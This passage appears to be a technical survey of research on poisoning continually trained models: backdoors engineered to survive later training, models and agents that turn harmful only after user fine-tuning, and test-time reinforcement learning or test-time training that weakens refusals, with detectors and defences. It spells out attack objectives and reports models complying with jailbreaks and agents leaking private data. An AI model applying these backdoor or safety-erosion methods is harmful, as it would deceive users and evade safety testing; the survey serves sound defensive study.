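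EWC can also set the penalty far too low, because its importance values ignore how weights act in combination. Suppose the loss on the old task rises by ½(d₁ + d₂ + … + d_n)², where d_i is the distance that weight i has moved. Each weight then has an importance of 1. If 100 weights all move by 0.01 in the same direction, the EWC penalty with λ = 1 is ½ × 100 × 0.01² = 0.005, but the loss actually rises by ½ × 1² = 0.5, which is 100 times as much. Nothing in ordinary training specifically favors such a direction, but an attacker who can compute the old task's loss searches for one. None of these studies measured how much of the damage arises this way.

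Abbasi and colleagues found that strengthening the penalty reduced BrainWash's effect only slightly and made the learner lose much of its overall accuracy. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, found that a stronger penalty can even increase the damage to old tasks. Their learner was penalized for changing its earlier predictions. Making this penalty ten times as strong raised the relative loss caused by a poisoned task from 3.1% to 7.1% on old tasks, but lowered it from 12.6% to 7.4% on later ones. A stronger penalty preserves more of the learner's skill on old tasks, so the attack may have more to destroy.

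Replaying real, clean images protects better. In further tests by Pawlak and colleagues, replaying from a store of 2,000 old images almost completely protected the other tasks when one task was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the earlier tasks was 73.9% without the attack and 73.8% to 74.7% with it. However, the attacker could poison only one task, which guaranteed that the stored images were clean. Pawlak and colleagues call this guarantee unrealistic.

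Generative replay offers no such guarantee because the system produces both the old images and their labels. For each new task, the previous version of the classifier labels the replayed images. If poison in Task 4 has made the classifier misclassify Task 1 images, the wrong labels will be used in training for Task 5. This may explain why, in Liu and Ditzler's experiments on rotation MNIST, flipping 1% of labels lowered generative replay's accuracy from 93.3% to 49.6%, but EWC's only from 63.2% to 60.8%. Pawlak and colleagues describe another weakness, which Kang, Shi and Zhang exploited in 2023. Their attacker adds a pattern that the generator fails to reproduce, so the replayed images lack a feature the classifier had come to rely on.

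A store of real images can itself become a target. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) notes that the store persists between updates, so an attacker who corrupts it once influences all later training. The attacker in that study changes the label of every stored example and needs no access to the model. In *Amnesia*, Sharshar, Kumar and Guizani (2026) lowered a standard replay learner's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 29.3% by manipulating only which clean examples were replayed.

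### Why the damage can go unnoticed

Developers who use weight penalties often do so because privacy or storage limits prevent them from keeping old data. Han and colleagues observe that such developers can check only the newest task before release. When the researchers attacked Task 1 in a learner using EWC, accuracy on that task fell by 30 points, but the developer's check would have shown 96.2% accuracy on the newest task instead of 97.0%.

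Validation accuracy can be misleading even for the newest task. Developers usually set aside part of the new data for validation, so if an attacker has poisoned all the new data, the validation images carry the same alterations as the training images. Pawlak and colleagues found that accuracy on such a validation set looked reasonable while accuracy on clean images was much lower. The developer also doesn't know what accuracy to expect on an unfamiliar task.

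Keeping a small set of test images from each old task would let a developer detect real forgetting. With 50 images, the drop in Han and colleagues' experiment would be from 45 correct answers to about 30. The same check would miss a false memory, because the stored images don't contain the trigger. None of these studies tried it, but a developer who must delete all old images could perhaps reconstruct some from a trusted earlier version of the model, as BrainWash does, and use them as a rough test.

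### Poisoning a task with ordinary blur

The attacks described so far require some knowledge of the old task, access to the model, or control over later test images. The attack by Pawlak and colleagues requires none of these. Their attacker supplies the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks, so the attack cannot target a particular old task.

The poison is ordinary image corruption, such as blur, with correct labels. In the more damaging version, the attacker blurs only half of the classes in the task. The model can then separate blurred classes from clear ones by the blur alone, so it learns less about what the pictures show. Pawlak and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. They used Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains the new model to keep giving the old model's answers. After they poisoned the third task,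 final accuracy fell from 62.3% to 43.8% on the earlier tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on the later ones. When they trained a model on all the classes together, the same blurred images did not harm the classes outside the poisoned task.

The attack requires a lot of poisoned data. On CIFAR-100, blurring 80% of the images in the chosen classes was much less effective than blurring all of them. Poisoning that much data may be feasible if a single supplier provides all the data for a task, but would be difficult if the developer mixes data from several sources.

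Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, focus on the harm to later tasks. In one of their six attacks, the attacker labels images of a 2 as 9 before the model has seen any real 9s, so the model learns a false association that it must later unlearn. They report that such poison can block new learning and cause forgetting in three learners, including two that rely on stored examples. They present attacks on future learning as new, although Pawlak and colleagues had measured that effect in 2025.

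These newer experiments still use small image networks. Abbasi and colleagues argue that large language models face a similar risk when developers keep updating them with new web data, but they did not test one.

### Detecting a poisoned task and undoing it

Pawlak and colleagues propose that developers save the model before each task, check it afterwards, and restore the saved version if the task looks poisoned. Their detector runs the task's images through the model before and after training, compares each layer's average activations, and adds up the differences from layer to layer. In their experiments, this sum rose faster after a poisoned task than after a clean one, so they used a task known to be clean to set the detector's limit.

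With the simplest limit, the detector caught 80% of the tasks in which every class was blurred and 60% of those in which only half the classes were. According to the paper, 8% of the tasks in this test were poisoned, but its percentages fit a set of 45 clean and 20 poisoned tasks, with one false alarm. If 8% were poisoned, about three in ten alarms for the half-blurred attack would be false. The developer would throw away a clean task after each false alarm, and the damage from any missed attack would stay in the model.

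The test also covers only ordinary image corruptions. An attack like PACOL, which alters as little as 1% of a task's images, would probably change the average activations much less than blurring half of the classes does.

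## Backdoors that survive later training

Ordinary backdoors usually fade when a model continues training on clean data. This is expected, because the model doesn't see the poisoned data again and each new task changes the weights that store the backdoor. But an attacker who plans for the later training can make a backdoor last, or can hide harmful behaviour that appears only after the model is trained further. These findings come from experiments that followed the work of Umer and colleagues. The false memories they planted don't show whether a backdoor survives clean training, because none followed the last poisoned task.

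### How ordinary backdoors fade

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, trained classifiers on half of MNIST or CIFAR-10 and then updated them 15 times. Each update used images that differed more from the originals, with the digits rotated another 4 degrees or the hue of the photographs shifted slightly further. The attacker poisoned 10% of the training data once, either before release or in the first update. The trigger was a small patch, a faint overlay or a slight warping of the picture. The researchers counted how many later updates it took before the trigger worked less than half the time.

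All three backdoors faded, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed steady. Backdoors from the initial training usually outlasted those planted during an update, and conspicuous triggers outlasted subtle ones. The backdoors faded sooner when the data drifted faster. Adding more poison helped the backdoors survive only up to a point, after which survival fell to zero.

That last result conflicts with the paper's theory, in which more poison takes more clean training steps to undo. The proof assumes a loss function with a single minimum, so clean training reaches that minimum from any starting point. A neural network has many sets of weights that fit the clean data, and some may keep the backdoor. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that clean training will remove the backdoor from a real network.

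The learning rate made a large difference for these backdoors, which the attackers had not designed to last. A constant rate of 0.5 removed the backdoors but cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 60% after 15 updates. A schedule that rose to 0.5 and fell back to zero within each update removed most backdoors in a single update and kept accuracy at 91%.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) found that backdoors faded even under Learning without Forgetting (LwF), a training method designed to preserve what a model has already learned. They planted three ordinary backdoors in a ResNet-18 during the first of five CIFAR-10 tasks. Heat maps for a picture of a dog showed the model relying on the trigger at first and on the dog's face later, and all three attacks eventually failed on that picture. Averaged over the five tasks, the attacks still succeeded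 73 to 75% of the time. If success started at 100%, it averaged about two thirds over the other four tasks.

### Hiding a backdoor in weights that barely move

Guo and colleagues then measured which weights change between tasks. In a small network trained on split MNIST, their measure of change was 3.93 under EWC and 9.52 under A-GEM, a replay method that stores old examples. EWC penalizes changes to weights to protect old skills, and this penalty can also preserve a backdoor.

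Some neurons change little even without a penalty. With A-GEM on split CIFAR-10, 200 neurons that were important for Task 1 changed by an average of 0.05 during later tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 random neurons. An appendix gives these figures as 0.30 and 0.90, a threefold difference instead of a sevenfold one. Different tasks relied on mostly separate neurons, with an overlap of at most 6.4% between any two tasks.

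The paper's two attacks use this stability differently. In the blind version, the attacker hides malicious code in a training program that the developer downloads. The code adds the trigger to a few pictures during training and changes the loss to

$$L_{\text{blind}} = \ell(X_{\text{clean}}, y_{\text{true}}) + \lambda\,\ell(X_{\text{trigger}}, y_{\text{target}})$$

It also tries to keep this combined loss from rising by more than 5% on any earlier task, which limits how far new tasks can erase the backdoor. The attacker never sees the data, but the code runs during every task, so this version doesn't show that a backdoor can survive clean training.

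The latent version does test that. The attacker controls the training of one task, including its labels and loss, and the developer trains every later task with clean code and data. The attacker ranks the neurons by their Fisher importance, the same measure that EWC uses, and takes the top 2%. From these they pick 70% if the learner limits weight changes, or 90% if it uses replay, and add 0.5 to the chosen weights. They then train the model to minimise

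$$L_{\text{latent}} = \ell(X_{\text{trigger}}, y_{\text{target}}) + \max\big(0,\ \ell(X_{\text{clean}}, y_{\text{true}}) - \varepsilon\big)$$

where ε is a tenth of the first term. Once the loss on clean pictures is below ε, the second term vanishes and training concentrates on the trigger.

Under EWC, the attack therefore puts the backdoor in the weights that the penalty protects most. A control experiment with A-GEM supports the idea. The backdoor's loss rose sharply from Task 2 onwards when the researchers embedded it in random neurons, but stayed low throughout when they used the important neurons.

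### How well the planted backdoors last

Guo and colleagues tested two networks on split MNIST, permuted MNIST and split CIFAR-10, using six continual-learning methods: EWC, SI, LwF, A-GEM, generative replay, and XdG, which switches on a different set of neurons for each task. The attacker put a 4-by-4 square in the corner of 5% of the Task 1 images and gave those images a false label. The table gives percentages for ResNet-18 on split CIFAR-10. The attack succeeds when the network assigns the attacker's label to an image with the square.

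| Learner | Accuracy, no attack | Success, latent | Accuracy, latent | Success, blind | Accuracy, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 86 | 90 | 82 | 95 | 82 |
| SI | 81 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 80 |
| LwF | 88 | 90 | 83 | 95 | 84 |
| XdG | 86 | 82 | 78 | 89 | 81 |
| Generative replay | 64 | 89 | 63 | 94 | 59 |
| A-GEM | 91 | 93 | 88 | 92 | 88 |

These figures are averages over tasks, so they could hide a decline towards the end. In a text experiment, a BERT language model learned ten pairs of newsgroups in sequence with XdG, and the attacker used a baseball player's name to make the model mistake hockey posts for baseball posts. The attack's success rate averaged 93.4% and was 85% after the last task. In tests that tracked the latent attack from task to task with EWC on permuted MNIST, the success rate never fell below 81%.

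With ResNet-18, the latent attack succeeded 90.8% of the time against learners that limit weight changes and 89.4% against replay learners. The attacker used more neurons against replay, so these results don't show that learners that limit weight changes are easier to backdoor. A fair comparison would need the same share of neurons for both.

The backdoor also worked with less uniform triggers. An orange ball placed in real scenes activated it in 86% of 200 photographs with LwF and 82% with generative replay.

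The researchers tried two defences, both with LwF. SentiNet looks for a region of the picture that dictates the prediction, and I-BAU searches for small changes that fool the model and retrains it to ignore them. The attack's average success rate fell only from 90% to 89.5% with SentiNet and 88% with I-BAU. However, the attacker had added a term to the loss to evade each defence, so the results are little guide to how well either would work against an unprepared attacker. Li and colleagues' learning-rate schedule would be a more direct test, since large steps might move even the stable weights.

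### A poisoned supplier and learners that use prompts

The attack in *Attack On Prompt* (Nguyen, Tran and Ho, 2024) needs only one malicious data supplier, rather than control of a whole task's training. The supplier alters at most 25 correctly labelled pictures and knows nothing about the model. The attack targets prompt-based continual learners, which keep a large pre-trained vision network frozen and learn a pool of prompts, here small vectors rather than text. For each picture, the learner selects the prompts whose keys best match the picture's features, and these prompts steer the frozen network.

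The attacker trains a surrogate learner on public images and searches for a trigger that steers any image towards the supplier's class. To make the trigger last, the attacker alternates between improving it and training the surrogate further, so the trigger has to work with prompts that keep changing. The trigger changes each pixel in the poisoned images by at most 16/255 of the brightness range, but the attacker triples its strength on the images meant to fool the finished model.

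The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures that the model assigned to the attacker's class. The benchmark is ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings in 200 classes, divided into 5, 10 or 20 tasks. The poisoned data was in the first task.

| Learner | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.2 |
| DualPrompt | 99.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 98.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
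| CODA-Prompt | 98.2 | 96.6 | 71.3 |

Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most about one point. Nguyen and colleagues attribute CODA-Prompt's greater resistance to its weighted mixture of all the prompts, in which the clean ones still have some influence. On a bird dataset, the new attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against L2P, compared with 14% for a standard attack without the changing surrogate.

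They also checked that the trigger was a real backdoor. When they optimised it with the usual cross-entropy loss, models that had never seen the poison still gave the attacker's label to 34 to 97% of triggered images, so the attack was mostly ordinary evasion. When they used a loss that scores each class separately, those models never gave the attacker's label, so the attack's success must come from the poisoned training data.

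### Language models that users fine-tune in several rounds

Many users download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who publishes such a model with a backdoor and has no further access to it. The backdoor makes the model refuse to answer when a prompt ends with a particular string of tokens.

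Their attack, P-Trojan, picks the tokens so that learning the backdoor and learning the clean task change the model in similar directions. If g_b and g_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, a small training step on clean data changes the backdoor loss to about

$$L_b(\theta-\eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos(g_b,g_c)$$

By the formula, clean training also strengthens the backdoor when the cosine is positive. On the smallest model, the cosine was 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for an ordinary trigger. After clean training, P-Trojan still worked every time, but the ordinary trigger's success rate had fallen from 100% to 70%. The formula can't be the whole explanation, because a cosine of 0.20 should have strengthened the ordinary backdoor too. Cui and colleagues compare the gradients only at the outputs of the last layer, not over all the weights.

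The attacker poisoned a task in which the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The user then trained the model first on clean reviews, and then on maths and programming problems with some clean reviews mixed in. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent at release and after each round of training.

| Backdoor method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed string of rare tokens | 46 → 0 → 0 | 87 → 4 → 2 |
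| Tokens that minimise the backdoor loss | 100 → 4 → 17 | 100 → 77 → 29 |
| Direct edit of the weights | 53 → 54 → 52 | 49 → 53 → 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 → 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 → 100 |

The direct edit seems durable, but it used a different set-up. If its target was one of the two review labels, a model with no backdoor would also score about 50%.

P-Trojan's perfect success rate depends partly on the user's efforts to prevent forgetting. When the user left the reviews out of the second round, success on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, and accuracy on reviews fell to 81%. Replaying clean reviews or freezing part of the model restored success to 100%, though freezing left the model almost unable to write programs. Replay didn't preserve the first two backdoors in the table, so it seems to work only when the backdoor is closely tied to the skill that the replayed data teaches.

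A detector that inspects the model's internal activations caught 99% of the triggered prompts but also flagged 10% of harmless ones. If one prompt in a thousand carried the trigger, about 99% of the flagged prompts would be harmless.

### Harmful behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning

An attacker can also use the later training as the trigger. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) introduced FAB (Finetuning-activated Adversarial Behaviors), an attack that needs no special pattern in the prompt. The published model behaves normally, but after a user fine-tunes it on harmless data, it inserts advertisements, refuses ordinary requests or complies with dangerous ones.

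To prepare the model, the attacker repeatedly simulates what the user will do. In each round they copy the current weights θ, train the copy for 50 steps on general instructions, and measure how far it is from the harmful behaviour. They then adjust θ to reduce

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_2\,L_{\text{harm}}(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)) + \lambda_3\,L_{\text{harm}}(\theta+\epsilon)$$

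where ft(θ) is the fine-tuned copy and L_harm is low when a model shows the harmful behaviour. The KL term keeps the released model's answers close to those of a well-behaved reference model, θ_ref. The last term adds random noise ϵ to the weights, so that the behaviour also emerges under kinds of training the attacker didn't simulate.

Suppose the harmful behaviour appears when a single weight exceeds 5, and fine-tuning usually raises that weight by about 1. The attacker releases the model with the weight at 4.5, so that fine-tuning will usually push it past 5.

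The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3.2 3B complied with, before and after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on four kinds of harmless data.

| Released model | Before | General instructions | Code | Maths | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Poisoned with FAB | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |

Fine-tuning also weakens the original model's safeguards, so the attack's effect is the difference between the rows. At release, the poisoned model looks slightly safer than the original.

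In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, the success of the advertising version of the attack varied widely with how the user fine-tuned the model, although they call the attack robust to the user's choices. After fine-tuning on medical questions, a 1B model inserted the advertisement in 43.6% of its replies. That fell to 8.8% when the user trained only a small set of added weights (a common method called LoRA), to 4.8% when the learning rate was cut to a fifth, and to 0.6% when it was doubled. An attacker who publishes a model for thousands of users may not mind, since the attack only has to work for some of them.

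### The same attack on agents, and a defence

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extends FAB to agents that call software tools or operate a computer from screenshots. For each input, the attacker specifies a safe action for the released model and a harmful one, such as sending private data to a stranger, for the fine-tuned model. One model can hide several such behaviours, and 100 steps of harmless fine-tuning activate them together.

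The next table shows the percentage of harmful actions before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with the paper's defence. The last column covers separate tests with tools or risks that the attacker didn't train for.

| Agent | Risks the attacker trained for | Other tools or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, tools | 1.0 → 98.7; defended 0.0 | 27 → 89; defended 7 |
| Granite-4.2-8B, tools | 0.3 → 97.3; defended 0.0 | 26 → 83; defended 26 |
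| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, screen | 10.5 → 81.6; defended 6.4 | 36 → 79; defended 22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, screen | 9.6 → 87.9; defended 0.0 | 7 → 41; defended 0 |

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned an unpoisoned copy of a language model on maths. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 9.5%, while the poisoned copy's rose from 0% to 61.5%. The agent experiments have no such control, so ordinary fine-tuning may account for some of the increase in the last column.

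The defence, LookAhead, exploits the attacker's need to make the released model look safe. Before fine-tuning, the user collects 50 harmful requests, the released model's responses to them, and a harmless version of each request. At every step, the system previews the next update and adds a penalty only if the update would make the original response to a harmful request less likely than it was at release, or make the same response more likely for the harmless version. For example, if the loss on a refusal to a harmful request was 0.2 at release and would rise to 0.5, the penalty is proportional to the increase of 0.3. If the loss would fall to 0.1, there is no penalty.

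LookAhead also remained effective when the user fine-tuned a poisoned Qwen3-4B on maths, medical questions and code in turn. Without a defence, the rate of harmful answers was 61.5%, 64.5% and 73.0% after the three stages. With LookAhead, it never exceeded 1.5%, and the model refused at most 5.6% of harmless requests. SafeDelta, another defence, limited harmful answers equally well but refused 14 to 18% of harmless requests. With a third defence, Lisa, the rate of harmful answers rose again to 23% in the third stage.

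The attackers in these tests simulated ordinary fine-tuning without LookAhead. An attacker who expected the defence could include it in the simulation, which would be a harder test. The defence also needs the stored responses to be mostly safe. When the researchers replaced a quarter of them with harmful ones, the smaller screen-operating agent's rate of harmful actions rose from 6.4% to 20.8%. The largest models in the study have 8 billion parameters.

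### Why a safety test at release is not enough

A test at release covers only the model's weights at that time. FAB optimises the model to pass such a test, and an ordinary backdoor passes because the testers don't know the trigger.

Users who fine-tune a model may test only the skill they wanted to improve. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned model scored 72.5% on maths and the unpoisoned one 73.2%, so a maths test would not have revealed the poisoning. Gloaguen and colleagues advise users to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, since the harmful behaviour appears within a few hundred steps. As a first check that takes less work, they suggest adding noise to the released weights or storing them at lower precision, either of which may make the behaviour appear.

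Repeating a backdoor test once may not be enough for a model that keeps learning, because the result can change with the training data and from one round of training to the next. A model poisoned to advertise did so in 0.1% of its replies after fine-tuning on general instructions, but in 48.3% after fine-tuning on medical questions. One of the ordinary backdoors in Cui and colleagues' study fell to 4% after the first round of clean training and rose to 17% after the second. A developer who updates a model once a month can test every version, but a system that changes its weights with each batch produces too many versions to test them all.

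## Language models that train on the prompts they receive

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse certain requests, and the model stores this behaviour in the same weights as its other skills. If the model then trains on the prompts it receives, the updates can change what it refuses as well as how well it reasons. Some systems keep these updates, while others discard them after a single request.

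### Rewarding the most common answer

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For maths problems, the score usually depends on a known correct answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, removed that requirement. In their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and a program extracts the final answer from each. The most common answer, ŷ, becomes the pseudo-label. Solution y_k then earns the reward

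$$r(y_k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer is } \hat{y}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and a training step on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more likely. The updated model then moves on to other problems and later returns to the same ones.

This raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, a US maths competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

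At the start of training on the AIME, only 37% of the pseudo-labels chosen by vote were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers were widely scattered. Suppose that ten of the 64 solutions give the wrong answer 12, six give the correct answer 15, and the other 48 give various other wrong answers. The vote picks 12, so the ten wrong solutions that gave it earn a reward and the six correct ones get none. The other 48 correctly get zero, so 75% of the rewards are right. But every solution that earned a reward is wrong, so a high share of correct rewards doesn't mean that training on that problem helps.

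### A majority can be wrong or unsafe

Suppose a model writes ten solutions. Six give the wrong answer, 12, and four give the correct answer, 15. The usual training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the group's average, which is 0.6 here. The wrong solutions score 0.4 above the average and the correct ones 0.6 below it, so the training step makes 12 more likely, and 12 may get seven votes in the next round.

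Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates the average push for a problem with two possible answers and three samples per vote. If p is the current probability of one answer, training changes its log-odds in proportion to

$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The push is +0.048 at p = 0.6 and −0.048 at p = 0.4. It always favours the answer that already leads, whether or not that answer is correct, as entropy minimisation does in image classifiers.

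Taking more samples doesn't help when the model usually gets a problem wrong. If each solution is correct with probability 0.4, a vote among five picks the correct answer 32% of the time, but a vote among 65 picks it only about 5% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this error from the chance variation that extra samples reduce. They add that an operator without outside information generally can't tell that the model's preferred answer is wrong, because a decisive majority looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

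The same process applies to a request that the model should refuse. If six of ten replies comply, and the program counts them as the same answer, training makes compliance more likely, just as it makes refusal more likely if six refuse.

For maths and logic, an outside check can break the loop. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second model turn each solution into a short program, ran the program, and counted each solution that passed as up to five votes instead of one. In the example above, if two of the four correct solutions passed and no wrong one did, 15 would win by twelve votes to six. On a set of logic puzzles, plain TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while the version with checks raised it to 78.5%. But no such program can determine whether a model should refuse a request.

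He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) find in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that rewards based on a model's own answers or confidence amplify its initial preferences. Accuracy rises at first but eventually falls. They still recommend such rewards for training on small test sets, where training avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. Their study covers tasks with checkable answers, not refusals.

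### Maths problems mixed with harmful requests

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested how TTRL affects a model's refusals. They ran TTRL on five models, ranging from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using problems from the AMC, another US maths competition. They added 60 harmful requests for every 100 maths problems. The requests came from one of three collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. They then tested each model on other requests from the same collection, and an automatic judge counted the harmful replies.

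The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with, before and after training.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

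Training on maths problems alone changed these rates by at most six percentage points in 14 of the 15 cases, so most of the large changes come from the added requests. The exception is Llama 3.2 3B on WildJailbreak, where maths alone cut compliance from 35% to 5%, further than the mixed training did.

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whichever behaviour already dominates on the added prompts. Most results in the table fit this conclusion, including the one increase in compliance, from 82% to 94%. But Qwen2.5 0.5B complied with 74% of the Llama Artifacts requests before training and none afterwards, and Llama 3 8B stayed at about 90%. Both should have become more compliant if training simply amplified the dominant behaviour.

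### Why refusals win the vote

Training strengthened refusals more than compliance, probably because of how the program identifies an answer. In these experiments, it took the last token of each reply as the label. Refusals tend to end in the same few stock phrases, so they share a label. Harmful replies differ in content and end in many different ways, which splits their votes. Khattar and colleagues give this explanation.

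It could also explain the result for Qwen2.5 0.5B. Suppose 48 of 64 replies comply and 16 refuse. If the refusals all end the same way, and no other ending occurs more than five times, the refusal label wins with a quarter of the votes. Training then rewards the 16 refusals and none of the 48 compliant replies. TTRL therefore amplifies the most common label, which may not belong to the most common behaviour. Counting the winning labels during training would test this explanation.

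The researchers also tried recording an empty label for any reply without a number. In some preliminary runs this reduced harmful compliance further, but the effect was not consistent across models and jailbreaks.

The experiments measured only harmful compliance and maths accuracy, so a lower rate of harmful replies doesn't prove that a model has become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The rate would also fall if the model began refusing everything or giving the same stock answer to every prompt.

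### The loss of maths accuracy

The next table gives the percentage accuracy on the AMC problems. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which Khattar and colleagues added harmless instructions.

| Model | Before training | Maths only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama Artifacts | With harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.4 |
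| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

Every mixed run ended with lower accuracy than training on maths alone. The Qwen models still improved on their starting accuracy, but eight of the nine Llama runs with harmful requests ended below theirs. For Llama 3 8B, the paper gives the maths-only result as 14.0% in one place and 11.0% in another, but the mixed runs scored below both.

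Part of the loss may come from training on about 12% fewer maths problems. The mixed runs lasted 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the added prompts, but maths problems made up only 62.5% of the mixture. This could explain a loss of one or two points, but hardly a loss of ten.

Judging from the training logs, a more direct cause seems to be that training reinforced giving a few easily repeated answers instead of working out each problem. Llama 3 8B began many solutions with nearly the same words whatever the problem. Llama 3.2 1B often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", even when the answer wasn't 0.

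Ding's model of training on many problems shows how one answer can spread in this way. All the problems share the network's weights, so each problem feels a push of its own and a push common to all of them. With N problems, the log-odds of problem i change in proportion to

$$\frac{F_i}{N} + \lambda^2\,\langle F\rangle$$

where F_i is the problem's own push from the earlier formula, ⟨F⟩ is the average over all problems, and λ measures how strongly the shared weights affect each answer. Suppose that 60% of the problems lean towards one answer with a push of +0.048, the rest lean the other way with −0.048, and λ² is 0.25. The shared term is then 0.0024. With ten problems, a problem in the minority feels a push of its own of −0.0048 and keeps its answer. With 100 problems, its own push shrinks to −0.00048, so the shared term wins and drags it towards the majority's answer.

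This agrees with a result from He and colleagues, whom Ding cites. Training was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the models learned to earn rewards without solving the problems. The mixtures in the study by Khattar and colleagues contained only about 130 prompts. However, a stock refusal fits many prompts, so it might spread through shared weights more easily than a particular number would, though neither paper tests this.

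### Harmless instructions and a simple filter

Harmless prompts can also weaken refusals. Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instructions from the public UltraFeedback dataset to the maths problems and tested the models on JailbreakV-28k. Harmful compliance rose from 27% to 38% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 9% to 22% for Llama 3.2 1B, and from 4% to 20% for Llama 3.2 3B. It rose by two or three percentage points for the other two models.

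The researchers suggest that rewarding the models for following instructions made them more likely to follow harmful ones too. Earlier research found the same side effect when developers fine-tuned models on harmless instructions. It is less clear how the vote would produce it here, because replies to open-ended instructions rarely end in the same token. The experiment shows that training on ordinary instructions can increase compliance with harmful ones, but it doesn't establish why.

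The researchers also tried a filter that gives no reward unless the winning label is a number. When they added plain harmful requests to the training of Qwen2.5 0.5B, the filter prevented both the change in refusals and the loss of maths accuracy.

The filter failed with both Qwen models when a single prompt contained both a harmful request and a maths question. The reply to such a prompt can end in a number and pass the filter, and the training step then reinforces the whole reply, including any harmful part. Without the filter, such prompts raised Llama 3 8B's compliance on JailbreakV-28k from about 1% to 45% and cut its maths accuracy to 3.3%. In two other tests, the increase in compliance didn't appear or faded before training ended.

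### Training on one request and then resetting

TTRL keeps its updates, so harmful requests can change how the model responds to later prompts from any user. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) studies systems that restore the original weights after each reply. An attacker can't harm other users' answers in these systems, but might get an answer that the original model would refuse to give.

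In the mildest version, the model trains only on the bare text of the request. It takes a few gradient steps to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where x_t is token t of the prompt, and then replies with the adjusted weights. This loss measures how well the model predicts the prompt. It contains no example of a harmful reply, but nothing in it protects the habit of refusing either.

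The researchers sent 50 harmful requests to each of seven models and sampled ten replies to each request. The table gives the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful reply when training changed only a small set of added weights (LoRA).

| Model | No training | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 26 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 38 | 16 | 4 | 14 |
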